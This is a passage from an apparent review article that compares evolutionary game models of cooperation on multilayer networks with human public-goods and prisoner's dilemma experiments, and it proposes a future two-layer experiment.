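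Weak-selection proofs also separate the layers in some cases, but only on average over random starting positions or new strategies. For best responders, the separation holds for every player and every arrangement, so overlap between layers cannot change how much players provide in either one. If six players play a best-shot game on a ring in each of two layers, any of the five equilibria in layer one can occur with any of the five in layer two, giving 25 combinations whether or not the rings are identical.

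This explains why overlap lowers the survival threshold in the multiplex simulations but does not affect best responders who choose their effort separately in each layer. Overlap can affect them when one effort counts in both layers or when they must divide a limited amount of effort between the layers.

### Dividing a limited amount between layers

Li and colleagues combined such a limit with imitation in a public-goods game. Each of 10,000 players had one unit to divide between two layers in steps of 0.1 and could keep some of it, so there were 66 possible strategies. Players split their contribution to each layer equally among their groups in that layer. Players had ten links per layer on average, so an average group had 11 members.

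A player usually updated its contribution in the layer where it earned more. It picked a neighbour there and compared payoffs from that layer only. The layers were still linked, because copying a higher contribution in one layer could force a player to give less in the other. If Ana gives 0.3 in layer one and 0.7 in layer two, then copies a neighbour who gives 0.6 in layer one, her contribution in layer two falls to 0.4.

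The limit can reduce a player's contribution to the other layer but cannot raise it. If Ana instead copies someone who gives 0.1 in layer one, she still gives 0.7 in layer two and keeps the remaining 0.2. In Zenou and Zhou's model, by contrast, players must use their whole budget, so effort withdrawn from one layer goes to another.

When one layer was a small-world network and the other an Erdős–Rényi network, nearly all players gave nothing in either layer unless r exceeded about 7.5. At that value, a contributor to an average group gets back 0.68 of each unit they give. Making one layer scale-free greatly increased cooperation. Li and colleagues attribute this to hubs, which can earn more than their neighbours even while contributing more. Cooperation also increased when players' numbers of links differed more from one layer to the other.

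In the homogeneous case, the limit would not affect a best responder. If everyone had exactly ten links per layer, a best responder would keep its whole budget at any r below 11, so the cooperation that Li and colleagues found at lower values of r again depends on imitation.

### Using incentives to change graded choices

*Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (Aurachman and Punzo, 2026) also allows intermediate levels of cooperation, but in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. One layer determines whom players play with, and the other determines whose behaviour they adopt and conform to. Without incentives, everyone moves towards full defection, whatever the two layers look like.

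That result follows from how players learn in the model. A player's level of cooperation responds to the payoff it would get from cooperating minus the payoff it would get from defecting, averaged over the player and its neighbours in the game layer. In a prisoner's dilemma, this difference is always negative. Players do not compare their actual payoffs with their neighbours', so cooperators gain no advantage by clustering. Although the learning process is labelled imitation, players respond to incentives much as best responders would.

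Aurachman and Punzo then calculate the rewards and penalties that lead to cooperation at the lowest cost, measured by squaring each incentive and adding up the results over time. In a mixed population, the incentive is twice the current disadvantage of cooperating, which turns the disadvantage into an equally large advantage. In their main example, the disadvantage falls from 1.45 at 10 per cent cooperation to 1.05 at 90 per cent, so the incentive falls from 2.9 to 2.1.

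On a network, each player has its own incentive, which depends on both layers and on everyone's current behaviour. Some players may receive rewards while others pay penalties. In simulations with ten players, these incentives produced nearly full cooperation and cost less than a constant incentive of 1.6 for everyone. Aurachman and Punzo calculate the cheapest incentives without conformity and add it back afterwards, so they do not prove that these incentives are the cheapest for the complete model.

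### How general are the economic results?

Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh write that earlier work on cooperation in multiplex and multilayer networks assumed binary choices and often considered only specific classes of graphs. This fairly describes most of the simulations, including those of Battiston and colleagues. But Li and colleagues had already let players divide their contributions, and the weak-selection condition of Su and colleagues applies to any two networks.

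The economic approach allows much more variety in the links. They can be one-way, differ in strength, and make efforts either substitutes or complements. Players can also have different costs and benefits. A single condition on the links can then cover many situations that would each require separate simulations.

However, this theory does not cover the standard public-goods game. It assumes that each further unit of effort adds strictly less benefit than the one before, whereas in the standard game every unit adds the same amount, so players have no target level of effort at which to stop. The theory also excludes benefits that rise sharply at a threshold and all-or-nothing choices such as those in the best-shot game. It therefore cannot predict whether cooperation survives at r = 3.75.

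Even where the theory applies, a unique equilibrium may involve little effort or none, because the uniqueness condition depends only on the links, while the amount of effort also depends on costs and benefits. The equilibrium is unique in the earlier prism of six players with link weights of 0.4. With a benefit of 1 − e^(−z) and a cost of 0.37 per unit, each player gives 0.45, although they would all do best if each gave 0.81. If the cost rises to 1.2, everyone gives nothing in the only equilibrium, although they would all be better off if each gave 0.28.

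A network with several equilibria can have a higher total payoff than one with a unique equilibrium. At the lower cost, the six players in the prism earn 2.78 in total. The two-sided network has the same number and strength of links, and in one of its equilibria the three players on one side give 1 each while the others give nothing. The total payoff is then 2.88, although the three who give earn much less than the three who do not. Knowing whether the equilibrium is unique is therefore not enough for a planner who wants more effort or a fairer division of it.

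## Do people cooperate across several groups as the models predict?

In most simulations, network reciprocity depends on players copying neighbours who earn more. In the multiplex models, players compare total income from all layers. People in experiments instead respond mainly to how much others in the same group contribute. They largely treat groups with different members separately, unless they have to fund the groups from one budget. A fixed network has helped people cooperate in some experiments but not in others.

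### Two groups with separate budgets

Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter (2003), in *Living in Two Neighborhoods*, had 126 people play two public-goods games at once for 20 rounds. They assigned participants in sets of nine to positions on an imaginary three-by-three grid. Each person was in one group with the two others in the same row and another with the two others in the same column. In effect, this is a small two-layer network with an edge overlap of zero. Participants had 20 tokens for each group and could not move them between groups. Each token contributed paid 0.6 to each of the three members, so r was 1.8.

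Participants gave more to whichever group had given more. If their neighbours in group one had contributed 10 tokens more in the previous round, they gave 7.5 tokens more to that group but only 0.7 more to group two. If their neighbours in group two had contributed 10 tokens more, they gave 6.6 more to that group and 0.2 more to group one. Neither effect across groups was statistically significant, and the data are compatible with the larger one being at most about 1.6 tokens. Roughly 11 per cent of participants did not respond to differences between their groups.

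Belonging to two groups did not change overall cooperation either. Another 48 people played the same game in just one group each. In both conditions, average contributions fell from about 12 tokens to about 3. The published version of the paper, *Living in Two Neighborhoods* (2013), adds a coordination game, in which most participants also adjusted their choices to each group separately.

These results count against a simple spillover, where generosity in one group makes people more generous in another. They are a weaker test of models that sum each person's payoffs across groups. Participants saw each group's average contribution and their own income, but not what a neighbour earned in that neighbour's other group, so they could not copy people with high total incomes. A good income from group two might also make someone reluctant to change what they do in group one, and estimates of how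 much people contribute would not show this.

### One budget for two groups

In *Divided Loyalists Or Conditional Cooperators?*, McCarter, Samek and Sheremeta (2014) linked the games through a shared budget. In each of 20 rounds, 104 students each divided 160 francs between two groups of four and a private account. Each franc contributed to a group paid 0.4 francs to every member of that group, so r was 1.6. The other three members were the same people in both groups for 40 participants, and all different for the remaining 64.

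Participants contributed an average of 17.7 francs per game when their two games had different members, 56.6 per cent more than the average of 11.3 francs when the members were the same. Across both games, these contributions were 22 and 14 per cent of the budget. The evidence is thin because the sessions with different members provide only four independent observations. Comparing these with the ten separate groups in the other treatment gives a p-value of 0.05.

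Overlap was thus associated with less cooperation in this experiment, whereas it helped cooperators survive in the 2017 simulations by Battiston, Perc and Latora. But the experiment does not test the mechanism in those simulations. When both games had the same members, they amounted to a single game, because a franc contributed to either had the same effect. Each group of four was also isolated, so a cluster of cooperators could not spread.

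When the two groups had different members, contributions to one group did depend on the other. After group one had contributed more than group two, participants gave 121 per cent more to group one than to group two. After group two had contributed more, they gave 171 per cent more to group two. When both groups had the same members, these differences were only 40 and 76 per cent.

McCarter and colleagues attribute the higher total to this shift towards the more cooperative group. Moving money between groups does not in itself raise the total, but it could if members of the favoured group responded by contributing more from their private accounts. They had room to do so, since participants kept more than three quarters of their budgets on average.

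### Two games between pairs

The closest recent experiment, *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025), uses two-player games. In it, 316 students in the UK played repeated donation games for at least 20 rounds. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the other player received 4 points in the high game or 3 in the low game. Some participants played one game, while others played both at once, with either the same partner or a different partner in each.

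| Treatment | Cooperation in high game | Cooperation in low game |
|---|---|---|
| One game only | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Both games, same partner | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Both games, different partners | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Playing two games reduced cooperation by 16 to 18 percentage points. In the low game, the text describes only the same-partner difference as significant, but the reported p-values are 0.056 for the same partner and 0.007 for different partners. The differences were already present in the first round, before anyone could respond to a partner. They may therefore come from making two decisions at once, although Falk and colleagues saw no drop in groups of three.

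Participants linked the games when they had the same partner in both. The next table shows Rossetti and colleagues' estimates of how likely participants were to cooperate in the high game.

| Cooperation received in the previous round | Same partner | Different partners |
|---|---|---|
| In both games | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| In the high game only | 64.8% | 84.2% |
| In the low game only | 38.7% | 30.0% |
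| In neither game | 19.8% | 20.5% |

If a partner cooperated in the high game but defected in the low one, participants often retaliated in the high game too. They hardly reacted when a different partner had defected in the low game. Behaviour visibly spilled over between different partners only after a defection in the high game, when cooperation from the other partner raised the chance of cooperating from 20.5 to 30.0 per cent.

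Donahue and colleagues' simulations predicted that linking games with the same partner would increase cooperation. People linked the games but cooperated less than those who played only one. Retaliating in both games can deter defection, but it also lets one defection damage cooperation in both.

### Does a fixed network help?

If a single network does not help people cooperate, there is little reason to expect a second layer to help. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether a single network helps in games of 24 people, each with five neighbours. They compared five networks, ranging from four separate groups of six to a random network. Players received 10 points in each of ten rounds and chose how much to contribute to a pool shared with their neighbours.

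Contributions fell at a similar rate on all five networks. In 23 sessions played entirely by people, the differences between networks were not significant in any round. But each network had only three to eight sessions, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

A much larger experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and co-workers (2012) used the prisoner's dilemma. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reanalyses its data. On a square lattice, 625 people had four neighbours each, while on an unequal network 604 people had between 2 and 16. Over 52 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60 to about 35 per cent on both networks. Hubs therefore did not raise cooperation in this experiment, although they do in many simulations where players imitate their neighbours.

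Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, did find a benefit. They placed people on a ring, where each had k neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave every neighbour b points, and players had to treat all neighbours alike. With c as the cost per neighbour, weak-selection theory for imitators under the death-birth rule predicts that cooperation succeeds on large networks if

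b/c > k

In a laboratory experiment with 109 students, k was 2 and b/c was 6. Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when people kept their positions, but declined when the researchers reshuffled positions every round. An online experiment with 1,163 people varied k and b/c among 2, 4 and 6. In the second half of its 15 rounds, cooperation was stable when b/c exceeded k and fell otherwise. Cooperation in the last round was significantly higher when b/c exceeded k than when the two were equal.

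The rule is stricter on small networks. For the donation game on a ring, the exact benefit-to-cost threshold under weak selection is 3 for eight people with two neighbours each, and 5.5 for 24 people with four neighbours each. The payoffs that Rand and colleagues classed as favourable also meet these thresholds.

They argue that most earlier experiments failed to meet the condition. Their comparison converts the payoffs of other games into an equivalent of b/c.

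| Experiment | Equivalent of b/c | Neighbours (k) | Stable cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and co-workers, 2010 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, 2007 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and co-workers, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 6 | 2 | Yes |

Low returns can explain the first two failures but not the next two. Rand and colleagues point out that Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell participants the payoff rules, so people may have experimented to learn them. They also note that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, with high-school students who may have experimented more. These explanations are plausible, but the lattice result remains a counterexample until someone repeats the experiment with more groups.

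In the public-goods game of Suri and Watts, each unit contributed returns M to the contributor and M to each neighbour, so the contributor's net cost is 1 − M. The condition requires the benefit to a single neighbour to exceed this cost, so M must be above one half. With groups of six, this means an r above 3.

### Copying success or returning cooperation

Suri and Watts showed participants what their neighbours contributed but not what they earned, whereas Rand and colleagues showed both. Only in the experiment by Rand and colleagues could participants have imitated better-off neighbours, as players in the simulations do.

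Other results by Suri and Watts show that people respond to cooperation even when cooperators don't earn more than others. In some sessions, the computer controlled four players who contributed either everything or nothing in every round. People contributed more when they were around full contributors and less when they were around non-contributors. This happened even in the separate groups of six, where everyone shares the same pool and a full contributor can never earn more than anyone else, so someone who copied only higher earners would not have copied a full contributor.

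Unlike copying success, responding to others in this way does not favour clusters. The computer players had a similar effect in the separate groups and on the random network, even though the random network had fewer than a tenth as many triangles. Links among neighbours made their contributions more alike, but as readily at a low level as at a high one.

Generosity also did not spread far. People next to two full contributors gave less than those next to one, perhaps because so much generosity tempted them to free-ride. People two steps away gave slightly less than they did in sessions without computer players.

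A tendency to give a little less than others can also explain why contributions fall over time. In round 10 of the two-group experiment, Falk and colleagues' estimates imply that someone whose neighbours had given 12 tokens in both groups would give about 11 to each. The neighbours then respond to this lower amount, and the small shortfalls add up. But people who copied better-off members of their group would also contribute less over time, so the decline alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

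*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) shows how such responses can cancel the benefit of a network. Its population contains cooperators, defectors and "moody" conditional cooperators, whose response to others also depends on their own last move. The level of cooperation is the same as in a well-mixed population. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* also concludes that the effect of a network depends on how individuals update their behaviour. It lists low returns, the positions of the first cooperators and learning to free-ride as other possible reasons for the mismatch with models.

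Even the success of the b/c > k rule does not show that people imitate, because people who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it could produce the same pattern. When the rule holds, one cooperating neighbour gives a cooperator more than the full cost of cooperating. At k = 2 and b/c = 6, for example, cooperating costs 20 points and one cooperating neighbour provides 60. The rule fails at k = 4 and b/c = 2, where cooperating costs 40 points and each cooperating neighbour provides 20, so a cooperator needs two such neighbours to break even.

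*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* offers a related explanation that does not require players to copy successful neighbours. In its simulations, players who learn from their own results cooperate more on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one when k = 2 and b/c = 6, but not when b/c = 2, which matches the experiments.

Participants also made choices that pure imitation rules out. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c exceeded k, and 14.1 per cent of the time in the other treatments. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation about one time in six in both cases. Frequent switches to defection break up clusters of cooperators, so a network needs a higher b/c to sustain cooperation. Rand and colleagues calculate that, at the 5.1 per cent rate, b/c has to exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and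 4.99 with four. The treatments in which b/c exceeded k met these requirements.

### What remains untested

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have had people play public-goods games on two layers of overlapping groups while varying how many links the layers share. *The structure of multiplex networks predicts play in economic games* reports a connection between such networks and people's behaviour, but that connection does not establish whose income people compare or which layer it comes from.

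The main untested assumption is that people copy a neighbour's behaviour in one layer because of income the neighbour earned in another. An experiment could use two identical layers in some sessions and two unrelated layers in others. In half of the sessions of each type, participants would see only their neighbours' total incomes. In the rest, they would see their neighbours' incomes in each layer separately. If the summed-payoff models describe people well, identical layers should help cooperation most when participants see only the totals. If people mainly return the cooperation they receive in each group, the way incomes are displayed should make little difference.

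The researchers would also have to decide whether participants can give intermediate amounts. Allowing this has little effect by itself in the models, but people may react differently. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, found that a continuous range of choices strongly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation also fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what others would do. Researchers running a two-layer experiment should therefore keep the choices and group sizes the same when they change the overlap.
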